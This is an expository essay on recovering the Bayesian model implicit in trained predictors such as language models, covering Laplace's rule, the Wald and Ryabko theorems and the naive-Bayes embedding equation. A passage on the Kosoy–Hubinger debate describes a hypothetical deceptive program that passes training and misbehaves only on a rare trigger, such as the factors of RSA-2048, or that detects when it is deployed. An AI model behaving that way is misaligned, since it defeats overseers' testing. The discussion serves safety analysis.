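# Recovering the Bayesian Model That a Trained Predictor Has Learned

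## What it means to recover a predictor's hidden model

A predictor is a system that takes the observations so far and outputs a probability for each possible next observation. Examples include weather-forecasting software and language models, which output a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Sometimes a statistician writes down a probabilistic model and derives the forecasts from it. With a neural network, nobody writes down such a model; training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the forecasts are good. Work on recovering a predictor's hidden model tries to determine which probabilistic model would yield the same forecasts, and whether anything inside the network functions as that model.

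A program that predicts coin flips gives an example of a hidden model. The program keeps count of the flips so far, n, and the heads among them, k, and outputs (k + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that the next flip will be heads. Before the first flip, the output is 1/2. After ten flips with seven heads, it is 8/12, or about 0.67. The code contains no explicit belief, hypothesis or starting assumption about the coin.

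Yet the output is exactly the forecast of an observer who reasons in the following way. The coin has a fixed bias θ, the long-run fraction of ones. This is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes. Before the first flip the observer considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and this starting distribution is the prior. If the bias is θ, a particular sequence of n flips with k ones has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it adds up to one, and the result is the posterior, the probability of each latent value after the data. To forecast the next flip, the observer averages the forecasts that the different biases would make, weighting each by its posterior probability. That average is the posterior predictive distribution.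 A coin of bias θ gives a one with probability θ, so the average is

∫ θ · θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ ÷ ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = (k + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace this analysis to work that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774.

A predictor's implicit model is the prior and likelihoods that would reproduce its outputs, whether or not anything inside it represents them. For this program, the implicit model is the flat prior and the coin-flip likelihood, and nothing in the program represents either one. It stores no θ and no curve over possible biases, only the formula Laplace got by working out the integral on paper.

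### From the program to a network

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to learn the coin-flip program from examples. The network had 20 LSTM cells (units that carry a memory from one step to the next) and was trained on sequences of ten flips, with a new coin drawn for each sequence. The training loss was the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each actual flip, summed over the sequence. It did not include the coin's bias. When they plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, the result was almost the same as the counting program's lattice, which has one point for each pair of heads and tails counts, so that heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same point.

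They could recognise the lattice because they knew what to look for, but nobody knows what to look for in most trained networks. Someone with the weights can compute the output for any input to any precision and still be unable to name the latent variables, prior or likelihoods that would account for those outputs.

Knowing all the training data is not enough to identify the predictor's hidden model either. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) study transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on sequences from a source whose prior the experimenters chose. With unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, such a network would output the posterior predictive distribution for that prior. A real network only approximates that distribution, so they ask which prior and posterior it has "actually internalized".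 *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares a transformer's losses with a Bayesian predictor's on the same sequences, which is possible because its experiments specify the training prior completely. No one has such a specification for text from the internet. In-context learning is a trained network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) counts our ignorance of the latent variable involved among the major obstacles to making this process more Bayesian.

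The word "Bayesian" has another use around neural networks that is easily confused with this one. A statistician who is uncertain about a network's weights can put a prior on them and use the training data to compute a posterior. The LessWrong post *Reminders* describes this process, in which a model and data yield a posterior over the parameters, which is then used to make predictions. The latent variable there is the weight vector, and the statistician does the inference from outside the network. In the recovery problem, the weights are known and stay fixed. The latent variables concern the source of the data, such as the bias of a coin, and the updating happens as the network reads a sequence. An ordinary network with a single set of weights can therefore have an implicit prior over coin biases. Computing a posterior over weights still leaves open what implicit model each setting of the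 weights amounts to.

### Three things one might want to recover

"The model" behind a predictor can mean the distribution over observations, a latent-variable model that generates this distribution, or a model whose variables correspond to things in the world. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The predictor already gives the distribution over observations, so this doesn't need to be recovered. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the forecast probabilities of each observation given the ones before it. For example, the coin program gives heads, heads, tails the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. More generally, Fortini and Petrone (2024) state in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that a rule that assigns a forecast to every possible history determines exactly one probability distribution over infinite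 sequences. Taken alone, a low log loss on test data is evidence only about this distribution.

A latent-variable model also states which hypotheses the forecasts average over and how much weight each one has. Consider the coin program before any flips, and again after 1,000 flips of which 500 were ones. The forecast is 1/2 both times, but in the implicit model the posterior over θ is flat in the first case and concentrated around 1/2 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. If the next flip is a one, the forecast therefore rises to 2/3 in the first case and only to about 0.5005 in the second. Someone with enough patience could learn all of this from forecasts alone, but the latent-variable model puts it in a form that a person can read. Fortini and Petrone, writing for statisticians who specify forecasts directly and skip the prior, warn that such a rule may contain an implicit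 model and prior anyway, and that revealing them matters "both practically and conceptually".

A latent-variable model that fits perfectly may still describe nothing real. A Pólya urn starts with one white and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned together with another of the same colour. After n draws of which k were white, the chance of white on the next draw is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so no predictor can do better on the urn than the coin program. But the urn contained no fixed bias when the drawing began, so the flat prior over θ reproduces the observations exactly while misdescribing the mechanism. Fortini and Petrone make a related point about an ordinary urn of unknown composition. The forecaster calculates as if someone had picked the composition at random before the drawing began, although nobody picked it that way, so the prior describes the forecaster's information.

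Recovering a model whose variables correspond to things in the world requires evidence about the world as well as about the predictor. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) builds this into its definition, which requires the network's computation to pass through a representation of the process that generated the data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a predictor of camera images from a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a suitable screen in front of the lens, the predicted image is the same as if the diamond had stayed. The distribution over observations covers only images, so it can't distinguish the two cases. A latent variable inside the predictor might, but someone would still have to show that the variable tracks the diamond. Christiano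 and colleagues named the problem of getting at such a variable "eliciting latent knowledge".

### Where the question came from

In AI safety, the question took shape in 2019 in posts by John Wentworth, an independent researcher. His *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* argues that designing ideal agents and describing existing ones call for different kinds of theorem. Someone designing an ideal agent needs an existence proof, which shows that at least one design has very strong properties. Someone describing existing agents needs a characterisation, which shows that every system with certain weak, realistic properties must have a particular form. His example is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements with finite computing resources. It was a large step forward for design but helps little with description, because bacteria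 and cats probably contain no logical inductors.

Wentworth focused on describing agents rather than designing them. He aimed to "back out" a system's wants, models and ontologies (the sets of things its models have variables for) from what one can physically observe of it. He originally wanted to describe organisms, neural networks and markets as agents. He also thought that description bears more directly than design on aligning AI with people, because pointing reliably to human values requires a theory of how things made of atoms can want anything. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he called for algorithms that can recognise map-making processes in the world, and said that recognising such processes is probably the hardest part of recognising agents.

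In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth recalled that *E. coli* was one of his starting points. The bacterium measures the sugar around it, keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and tumbles in a random new direction when the concentration falls. Biologists describe this as collecting information and keeping an internal model, but the equations they write down describe a dynamical system in which no such model appears. He saw the same mismatch in neural networks and asked, "How do I back out something that is semantically its world model?"

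Wentworth's other starting point was the financial market. Coherence theorems imply, roughly, that a trader whom nobody can exploit for a sure profit acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Markets are very hard to exploit, so Wentworth looked for the market's utility function and its Bayesian model. His search failed because, as economists already knew, even an ideal market need not have them. The prices at which a market will trade depend on how earlier trades spread wealth among the traders, so two markets with the same total holdings can accept different rates of exchange. The theorems assume that there is no such dependence on history. A general argument that some system ought to be Bayesian is therefore a reason to look for a model in it, but doesn't prove that it has one.

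In 2019, Wentworth explained how he wanted to use a theory of embedded models to find the hidden model in a neural network optimised by gradient descent or a cell optimised by evolution. General arguments suggest that optimal reasoning approximates Bayesian inference. Because the environment is causal, the system's reasoning should approximate Bayesian inference over some causal model, which specifies which variables influence which. The remaining task is to check whether the system does this and which causal model it uses. For one simple family of models, he wrote the check as an equation that only some computations can satisfy.

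One can doubt that the check has a definite answer. On the view that philosophers call the intentional stance, observers ascribe a world-model to a bacterium because this helps them predict what it will do. The bacterium has no world-model to discover, and several different ascriptions may help about equally. Wentworth replied that some systems unambiguously implement a given probabilistic model and others do not, and that this holds even when the match is only approximate. The coin program partly supports him, because its outputs fit a flat prior over a fixed bias, while those of a program that always outputs 1/2 do not. But the doubt still applies to the choice between a Pólya urn and a fixed coin of unknown bias, since both account for the same outputs.

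### Reasons for wanting the model

The vault example shows one reason to recover a predictor's hidden model. Information that shapes the predictor's forecasts may never appear in them, so someone who could read its latent variables might learn something about the world that no forecast of a camera image reveals.

Another reason is to inspect assumptions. The coin program's flat prior spreads probability over a continuum, so it gives zero probability to the single value θ = 1, a coin that always lands heads. As *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) explains, no run of heads can then raise that probability. After n heads in a row, the program's forecast for the next flip climbs towards 1 as n grows, but multiplying its successive forecasts always gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that the next n + 1 flips will all be heads. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote Augustus De Morgan on the same oddity: after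 100 confirming instances, with 1,000 still to come, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all of them agreeing. Few people would spot the assumption behind these results in the expression (k + 1)/(n + 2), but it is easy to see in the prior.

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different prior. It puts probability 1/2 on the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads and spreads the other half evenly over all biases. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is 11/12 (about 0.917) under Laplace's rule and 143/144 (about 0.993) under Haldane's prior. The probability that the next eleven flips all land heads is 1/2 under Laplace's rule and 23/24 under Haldane's prior.

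The comparison also shows why people who need to predict a system's behaviour on new inputs want its model. A single tail rules out the always-heads hypothesis and leaves only the flat part of Haldane's prior, so the two rules give identical forecasts from then on. Someone who compared their forecasts after ten flips of a fair coin would see a difference in about one trial in 1,024, and could easily conclude that they were the same program. The priors would have shown immediately that the rules differ until the first tail. Hubinger and colleagues have the same worry on a larger scale. They argue that if all we know about a system is that it was trained to predict, it could do anything on inputs unlike its training data, and nobody can use it safely without some idea of what it is doing. Their working assumption is that it uses a network of hidden states that represent aspects of the world,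 but they list alternatives, including a loose collection of heuristics.

A recovered model helps us anticipate the predictor's output on new inputs only as long as the predictor's computation still matches the model. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network's accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well it generalises. The network in their coin experiment was trained on sequences of ten flips. A flat prior implies a forecast for the thousandth flip, but we would have to test whether the network gives the same forecast.

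## Theorems linking good prediction to Bayesian models

Any predictor's forecasts determine one distribution over sequences, so *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) treats predictors and sources of data as "objects of the same kind". Every predictor is therefore Bayesian in a trivial sense. Its forecasts are those of an observer who gives prior probability 1 to a single source, the distribution that the predictor defines. This requires no theorem and reveals nothing about hidden variables.

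The claim becomes substantive once we fix a set of sources in advance and ask whether the predictor is a Bayesian mixture over that set, meaning a weighted average of the sources with the prior as the weights. For example, a program whose forecasts follow the gambler's fallacy is not a mixture of coins with fixed biases. Like the coin program, it counts n flips and k heads, but it outputs (n − k + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability of heads, so a run of heads lowers the forecast for another. These forecasts define a valid distribution over sequences, which gives probability 1/3 to the event that the first two flips match. A coin of bias θ gives this event probability θ² + (1 − θ)², which is always at least 1/2, so any mixture of coins must also give it at least 1/2.

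The useful question is therefore how close a good predictor must come to a mixture over some sensible set of sources. (A separate family of theorems starts from agents that achieve goals and derives a world model from their choices.)

### Wald's complete class theorem

The oldest result concerns decisions in general. A statistician observes data whose distribution depends on an unknown parameter, makes a choice, and suffers a loss that depends on the choice and the parameter. A decision rule assigns a choice to each possible set of data, and its risk is its expected loss at each value of the parameter. A Bayes rule minimises the average risk under some prior over the parameter. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under weak conditions, for every decision rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no greater at any value of the parameter.

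Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves a version for finitely many parameter values and bounded losses, using a picture. With two parameter values, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its two risks. Rules that choose at random between other rules fill in the region between the points. For example, a rule with risks 1 and 4 and a rule with risks 4 and 1 each fail to beat a third rule with risks 2.7 and 2.7, but tossing a fair coin between the first two gives risks of 2.5 and 2.5, which are lower at both parameter values. Admissible rules, which no other rule beats, lie along the lower-left edge of the region. Each prior corresponds to a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of the two prior probabilities. As this line slides up from the origin, it first touches the region at a Bayes rule for that prior. Varying the slope traces out the whole lower-left edge,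 so every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.

With infinitely many parameter values, the proof needs further conditions. Wald's earlier work required the set of possible distributions to be compact, which rules out sets whose members can run off to infinity, such as the normal distributions with variance one, whose mean can be any number. It also required the loss to vary continuously with the true distribution. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) removed the continuity condition. It also dropped compactness for discrete data and, for continuous data, replaced it with the milder requirement that some countable list of distributions comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Rougier's version excludes log loss because log loss has no upper bound. A predictor that gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite loss.

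A more serious limit for finding a Bayesian model inside a network is that Wald's theorem characterises only admissible rules, meaning those that no other rule beats. A trained network is almost certainly inadmissible. Rougier points out that someone who learns that their rule is inadmissible knows that some Bayes rule beats it, but not which one. Statisticians still routinely use maximum likelihood estimates in problems where Stein's paradox shows that another estimator has lower risk. The theorem does not bound how far an inadmissible rule is from the Bayes rule that beats it.

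### Ryabko's theorem for sequences

The results for prediction are sharper, and they rest on a fact about mixtures. If a source has weight w in a mixture, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the source gives it. The mixture's log loss therefore exceeds the source's by at most log(1/w) for any sequence of any length. For example, if log loss is measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), a mixture of 1,024 equally weighted sources has a log loss at most 10 bits higher than that of the best source.

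This argument fails for sets too large to list, such as the set of all possible coin biases, because almost every member must then have weight zero. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, proved a result that covers every set of sources over a finite alphabet. Write Lₙ(μ, ρ) for the expected extra log loss of a predictor ρ, compared with the source μ itself, when μ generates n symbols. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from μ to ρ,

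Lₙ(μ, ρ) = Σ μ(x) log [μ(x)/ρ(x)],

with the sum running over all sequences x of length n. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Now let C be any set of sources and ρ any predictor. Ryabko's theorem is that some mixture ν of countably many members of C satisfies

Lₙ(μ, ν) ≤ Lₙ(μ, ρ) + 8 log n + O(log log n)

for every source μ in C and at every step n. The sources can have unlimited memory, change abruptly or be entirely deterministic, and the set needs no structure at all. Wald's theorem needs conditions but covers many kinds of loss, while Ryabko's needs none but covers only this one.

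Over a million symbols, log n is about 19.9, so the main term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol. Ryabko's explicit constants bring the total to a little under 190 bits for a two-symbol alphabet. Whether this is small depends on how much there is to learn. Blind guessing loses a million bits on a million binary symbols, so 160 bits is negligible by comparison. But for a coin of unknown bias, the best achievable extra loss from not knowing the bias is about ½ log n + 1, or 11 bits over a million flips, and the theorem allows more than ten times that. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, notes that the constant matters in such cases and leaves open whether the log n term is necessary.

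The proof covers the possible sequences with a short enough list of sources. For a fixed n, Ryabko compares each source μ with ρ on the sequences of length n. He first sets aside the sequences whose probability under μ is less than 1/n times their probability under ρ. When μ generates the data, these occur with probability at most 1/n. He then sorts the remaining sequences into bands by how many bits μ gains over ρ on them.

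A greedy procedure can build a list of sources for a band in which the gain is about g bits. It first picks the source whose sequences in the band have the largest total probability under ρ, then repeatedly picks the source that adds the most new probability under ρ. The additions never grow and sum to at most 1, so after l picks, each source's uncovered sequences in the band have total probability at most about 1/l under ρ. Within the band, a source gives its sequences about 2ᵍ times the probability that ρ gives them. The uncovered sequences therefore have probability at most about 2ᵍ/l under the source, so a list somewhat longer than 2ᵍ leaves little of any source's probability in the band uncovered.

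The prior gives the l-th source on the list a weight of roughly 1/l. Spreading the weight over about 2ᵍ sources adds about g bits to the mixture's loss, but each source's loss is about g bits lower than ρ's on the sequences it covers, so the two cancel. Making the list slightly longer than 2ᵍ and combining the lists for every band and every n adds a total of 8 log n to the loss.

The list depends on ρ, so the theorem gives each predictor its own mixture. The inequality guarantees only that this mixture predicts not much worse than ρ. The mixture may predict far better, and its forecasts may be very different from ρ's. For example, a program that always outputs 1/2 has a matching mixture over coins, as every predictor does, but this doesn't show that the program has learned about coins. The coin program with its flat prior predicts a biased coin much better than that program does.

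The mixture that matches a predictor's loss can also consist entirely of deterministic sequences, even when the predictor is a biased coin. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, considers all the fixed sequences in which a third of the symbols are ones in the long run. A coin of bias 1/3 loses about 0.918 bits per symbol on each of them, and no predictor can guarantee a lower loss on all of them. Ryabko constructs a mixture that achieves the same long-run loss using only fixed sequences from this set. Even a close match in loss is therefore only weak evidence of what kind of source a predictor's hidden model contains.

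The same paper relates the result to Wald's. Some long-run loss is unavoidable in this example, and whenever that is so, every predictor can be beaten. An equal mixture of the predictor and any source on which it does badly has no long-run loss per symbol on that source, and on any other source it loses at most one bit more in total than the predictor does. There are therefore no admissible predictors for a theorem to characterise. Still, for every predictor, some Bayesian mixture does at least as well in the long run on every source in the set.

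Ryabko also showed that the overhead cannot always be constant. Let the sources be all binary sequences that contain only 0s from some point on, and let the comparison predictor be a fair coin, which loses exactly n bits over n steps. Under any prior, the total weight on sequences with a 1 at step n or later shrinks to zero as n increases. This weight is divided among the 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible beginnings of length n that end in 1. Some beginning therefore gets so little weight that the mixture loses more than the fair coin, and the gap grows without limit as n increases. The gap may grow arbitrarily slowly, however, which leaves a wide range between this lower bound and the upper bound of 8 log n.

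### When the true source is outside the set

Ryabko's upper bound holds in the realizable case, where the true source belongs to the set C. In the non-realizable case, the members of C serve only as a comparison, and a predictor is judged by its regret, which is its extra loss relative to the best member of C on the observed data. Ryabko proved that for some sets C, every Bayesian mixture has regret that grows in proportion to n on some data, even though another predictor has regret that grows more slowly than n on all data.

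His example uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2. For a fixed frequency p below 1/2, C contains one predictor for each sequence of zeros and ones in which the share of ones approaches p. As long as the data match its sequence, the predictor gives probability p to a one and 1 − p to a zero. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2 with certainty forever. With p = 0.11, each predictor loses about 0.5 bits per symbol on its own sequence.

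A single coin with p = 0.11 does just as well on every one of these sequences, and a small addition handles data that turn into endless twos. A mixture over C does much worse. Each member drops out of the mixture as soon as the data depart from its sequence, so predicting well also requires identifying the right sequence among exponentially many. This adds another 0.5 bits per symbol on average, for a total loss of about one bit per symbol, which is no better than guessing between zero and one. Over a million symbols, the mixture loses about half a million bits more than the coin, compared with an allowance of about 160 bits in the realizable case.

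This cannot happen with a countable set, because each member then has a positive weight w and the mixture's regret against that member is at most log(1/w). Ryabko argues that the failure also affects other ways of combining the predictors, and recommends choosing a set large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if some loss then becomes unavoidable.

This advice creates a dilemma for anyone trying to recover a hidden model. A small set of sources, such as coins or simple grammars, would keep the model readable. But the source of internet text is surely not in any such set, so a network might predict that text well without resembling any mixture over the set. Enlarging the set to include the source makes the theorem apply again but weakens its conclusion. If the set contains every distribution, then every predictor is a mixture over it, including the one whose predictions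 follow the gambler's fallacy.

### What training on log loss implies

Wald's and Ryabko's theorems compare a predictor with Bayesian rivals. A simpler fact about training says how close the predictor itself must be to one. Suppose the sources come from a known prior. For each training sequence, the experimenter draws a source θ with probability P(θ) and then draws a sequence x from that source. The average probability of x is

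ξ(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ),

which is the Bayesian mixture with the experimenter's prior as its weights. A predictor ρ has log loss −log ρ(x) on the sequence. This depends on x but not on which source produced x, so averaging over sources and sequences gives −Σ ξ(x) log ρ(x). The mixture's own average loss is −Σ ξ(x) log ξ(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

average loss of ρ − average loss of ξ = Σ ξ(x) log [ξ(x)/ρ(x)],

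which is the KL divergence from the mixture to the predictor. No predictor can have a lower average loss than the mixture, and any predictor that equals it must give the same forecasts after every history that can occur in training.

Two flips of a coin with a flat prior over its bias are enough to check this. The mixture gives probability 1/3 each to two heads and two tails, and 1/6 to each of the other two outcomes, so its average loss is about 1.918 bits. A program that always outputs 1/2 loses 2 bits, an excess of 0.082. The first flip contributes nothing to the excess, because both forecasts are 1/2. On the second flip, the mixture gives probability 2/3 to a repeat of the first result and the program gives 1/2, and the KL divergence between the two forecasts is 0.082 bits.

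The excess loss always splits in this way into one term per step, each measuring the average gap between the two forecasts. A predictor whose average loss is close to optimal must therefore give nearly Bayesian forecasts on typical training histories. For example, if the average excess is 0.001 bits per symbol, Pinsker's inequality implies that the two forecasts' probabilities for any event at the next step differ on average by at most about 0.019.

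Ortega and colleagues built their account of meta-learning on this property of log loss. In meta-learning, a network trains on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones. They explain why the network never needs to see θ or compute a posterior. Among training sequences that begin with a given history, the next symbols already follow the posterior predictive distribution. With the flat prior, for example, two thirds of the sequences that begin with heads continue with heads. A network that fits these frequencies by regression makes the same predictions as Bayesian updating, and the work of inference moves from prediction to training. Researchers call this amortised inference, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) summarises the theory in those terms. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested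 the theory's prediction experimentally and found that trained and Bayes-optimal agents behaved alike.

Although the identity is exact, measuring the excess requires ξ, which nobody has for internet text, so we cannot tell from a language model's loss alone how close the model is to the optimum. The identity also does not determine a unique prior and set of sources, because the same ξ can usually be split into sources and weights in more than one way.

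Knowing which sources belong in a mixture does not determine their weights either. In one of Ryabko's examples, the k-th source emits k zeros and then only ones, while the data are all zeros. Over a thousand steps, the mixture loses about 11 bits if the prior weights are proportional to 1/k², but 999 bits if they are proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. Ryabko's general theorem shows that a good prior exists, but in his 2018 paper he calls finding a general method for constructing one the most important direction for further research.

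A predictor can also match a mixture's loss while computing its forecasts differently. For example, a table could list the coin program's forecast for each of the 1,023 possible histories before one of the first ten flips. The table would have zero excess loss on sequences of ten flips without keeping a running count of heads, as the coin program does.

A different problem is that the mixture may require far more computation than any real network can do. Suppose each training sequence comes from a secure cryptographic generator with a secret 128-bit seed. An ideal Bayesian who tries every seed loses at most 128 bits in total, however long the sequence, because after enough symbols only the right seed fits. A feasible predictor can do no better than treat every symbol as a fair coin flip, which loses a million bits over a million symbols. This predictor is still Bayesian, but relative to a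 model of fair coins rather than the model that generated the data. A network trained as well as possible may therefore have an implicit model that differs from the one that generated its training data, because the true posterior takes too much computation.

Finally, the identity weights each history by its probability under ξ. A history that never occurs in training contributes nothing, so the forecasts after it can be anything. Forecasts after rare histories are almost as unconstrained. If a history has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the predictor's next forecast can differ from the mixture's by a KL divergence of 100 bits while adding only 0.0001 bits to the average loss.

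### Whether every good learner is approximately Bayesian

AI safety researchers have debated how well Bayesian theory describes real learning systems. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, expects any effective learning algorithm to be approximately Bayesian, in the sense that one should be able to prove it learns from reasonably little data relative to some sufficiently rich prior. She accepts that this may be hard to prove for a given algorithm, but sees no sharp distinction between Bayesian methods and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small adjustments that reduce the loss.

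Ryabko's theorem gives this view less support than it might seem to. It supplies a Bayesian mixture that does about as well as the learner, whereas Kosoy's argument requires a learner that does about as well as a Bayesian with a rich prior. If the prior didn't have to be rich, the claim would be trivial, because every predictor matches the Bayesian whose prior contains only that predictor. The strength of the claim therefore depends on which sources the prior has to cover.

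Kosoy's exchange with Evan Hubinger began with a proposal for safe learning in which a system keeps many hypotheses, tracks their posterior probabilities and acts only when they agree. Hubinger doubted that anyone would train systems in a way that looks Bayesian. He argued that exact Bayesian inference takes so much computation that, for almost any amount available, people would do better with a more efficient method such as gradient descent. He agreed that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian at some level, but denied that it therefore has the useful properties of Bayesian inference. If training finds something like the single most probable hypothesis under a prior that favours simplicity, it does not provide the other probable hypotheses that the proposal needs. Kosoy suggested obtaining them by training from several random starting points. Hubinger replied that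 networks trained by the same process probably behave very similarly, so repeated runs would add little variety.

Kosoy then proposed to train a predictor on artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior and let it ask a person for help when it was unsure. The experimenters could compare its training score with the theoretical optimum. This comparison is close to the reasoning behind the excess-loss identity, and the prior is known because the experimenters chose it.

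Hubinger objected that training uses local search, which tends to find programs that are easy to reach. The existence of a correct program does not help if the search finds a deceptive one that behaves equally well in training. Such a program might misbehave only when it sees a signal that the trainers cannot produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testing on more environments would catch random failures but not this one. Kosoy answered that if deployment is another draw from the same prior, no signal can distinguish it from training, so the program cannot save its misbehaviour for deployment. She thought Hubinger was really objecting to the assumption of realizability, which Bayesian proposals also need, rather than to gradient descent. Hubinger agreed that this was the difficulty on her definition, but seriously questioned whether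 the assumption could hold in practice. He expected competitive systems to need text from the internet or contact with the world, from which they could work out whether they were still in training.

Both positions are consistent with the theorems. When deployment repeats the training distribution, a near-optimal score constrains the predictor's behaviour regardless of which program the search found, which supports Kosoy's position. But the factors of RSA-2048 have practically no chance of appearing in training, so a near-optimal score does not constrain what the predictor does after seeing them. This is the case that worries Hubinger.

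Richard Ngo makes a broader objection to what he calls strong Bayesianism. He lists ways of thinking that clearly conflict with the Bayesian ideal but work well in practice, and he doubts that an ideal that ignores computing limits can guide real reasoners. A perfect Bayesian knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it would have solved all of mathematics. Real reasoners are uncertain about such consequences, and Ngo asks for even one realistic problem in which this uncertainty does not matter much.

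A defender of the ideal replied that many problems are small enough to treat as self-contained. For example, someone guessing who voted on a forum post can list the possible voters, assume they vote independently and update on the final score. Many standard statistical methods, including forms of regression, are Bayesian inference under stated assumptions, and if those assumptions hold, no method can do better on average. The defender conceded that it is always unclear whether they hold in reality.

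The cryptographic example supports Ngo's view, because the ideal Bayesian there is a poor guide to what any feasible predictor will do. But his critic is right about the coin, where the exact forecast can be computed from two counts that a small network can learn to keep. These examples suggest that the training distribution is a good first guess at a network's hidden Bayesian model when the posterior is easy to compute. Otherwise, the model that best describes the network may be cruder than the one that generated the data.

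## When a computation contains a Bayesian model

Researchers have proposed several definitions of when a computation contains a Bayesian model, all of which require more than predicting well. Each uses a map that translates outputs or internal states into probabilities, and whether a computation qualifies depends heavily on which maps the definition allows.

### An equation for naive Bayes

Wentworth starts with the example of a seismologist who knows no statistics. The seismologist has earthquake sensors scattered over an area, some more reliable than others. She gives each sensor two scores by intuition, one for when it goes off and one for when it stays quiet. A high total suggests an earthquake.

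This procedure matches a standard statistical model called naive Bayes. Its latent variable θ is whether an earthquake is happening, and it assumes that the sensors err independently of one another, given θ. The likelihood of all the readings x₁, …, xₙ is then the product of the likelihoods of the individual readings. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so Bayes' rule becomes

log [P(θ | x)/P(not θ | x)] = log [P(θ)/P(not θ)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | θ)/P(xᵢ | not θ)].

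The left side is the posterior log odds of an earthquake. On the right, the first term is the prior log odds, and each term in the sum is the evidence from one sensor. The seismologist's scores correspond to these evidence terms. For example, with natural logarithms, scores of +2 and −1 fit a sensor that goes off in about 67% of earthquakes and 9% of quiet periods. Wentworth's point is that the seismologist is using this model even if those rates are wrong for the real sensor.

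To generalise this, let f(x) be the output of some computation on the inputs x. Wentworth counts a naive Bayes model as embedded in f if there are functions G, g₁, …, gₙ and a constant c such that, for every possible x,

G(f(x)) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

We know f and solve for the rest. G translates the output into posterior log odds, c is the prior log odds, and each g gives the evidence from one input. If θ has more than two values, we choose one as a reference, and each other value has its own equation comparing it with the reference. This embedding equation is a variant of Pexider's equation, and whether it has a useful solution depends on f.

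For the seismologist, f is the sum of the scores, so the equation holds with G(y) = y, c = 0 and the scores as the g's. A program that multiplied positive scores would also satisfy the equation, with G as the logarithm. The seismologist's solution is not unique, because the equation also holds with G(y) = y − 5 and c = −5. This change leaves the evidence from each sensor the same but lowers the prior probability of an earthquake from 1/2 to about 0.7%.

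The exclusive-or of two binary inputs fails the test. This function outputs 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, so the equation imposes four conditions:

- G(0) = c + g₁(0) + g₂(0)
- G(0) = c + g₁(1) + g₂(1)
- G(1) = c + g₁(0) + g₂(1)
- G(1) = c + g₁(1) + g₂(0)

Adding the two conditions for G(0) gives 2G(0) = 2c + g₁(0) + g₁(1) + g₂(0) + g₂(1). Adding the two for G(1) gives the same right-hand side, so G(0) = G(1). The only solution is therefore a model whose posterior is the same for all inputs.

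A model with dependent inputs can still fit. Suppose the two inputs differ 90% of the time if θ is true and match 90% of the time if it is false, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases. Neither input is evidence about θ by itself, but together they are strong evidence. With even prior odds, θ has probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.1 when the output is 0. Whether a computation embeds a Bayesian model therefore depends on the structure one assumes. If any dependence among the inputs is allowed, every function embeds one, because one can always choose joint likelihoods for the inputs that make the posterior a function of the output.

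The result also depends on which part of a computation one tests. Suppose two sensors each score +1 if they go off and −1 if they don't, and an alarm sounds if the total is above zero, which happens only when both go off. The total passes the test, but the alarm fails because it stays silent for three of the four combinations, which forces both g's, and therefore G, to be constant. Wentworth proposed applying the test to any piece of a larger computation, which would find the total in this example.

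One commenter asked what prevents G and the g's from being constants, since constants solve the equation for every f. Wentworth agreed that the definition needs a further assumption to rule this out, but did not know which one was right. The simplest is that the functions are monotonic, meaning each always rises or always falls. Wentworth thought mathematicians usually choose it for convenience rather than a principled reason.

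### Beliefs that follow a machine's states

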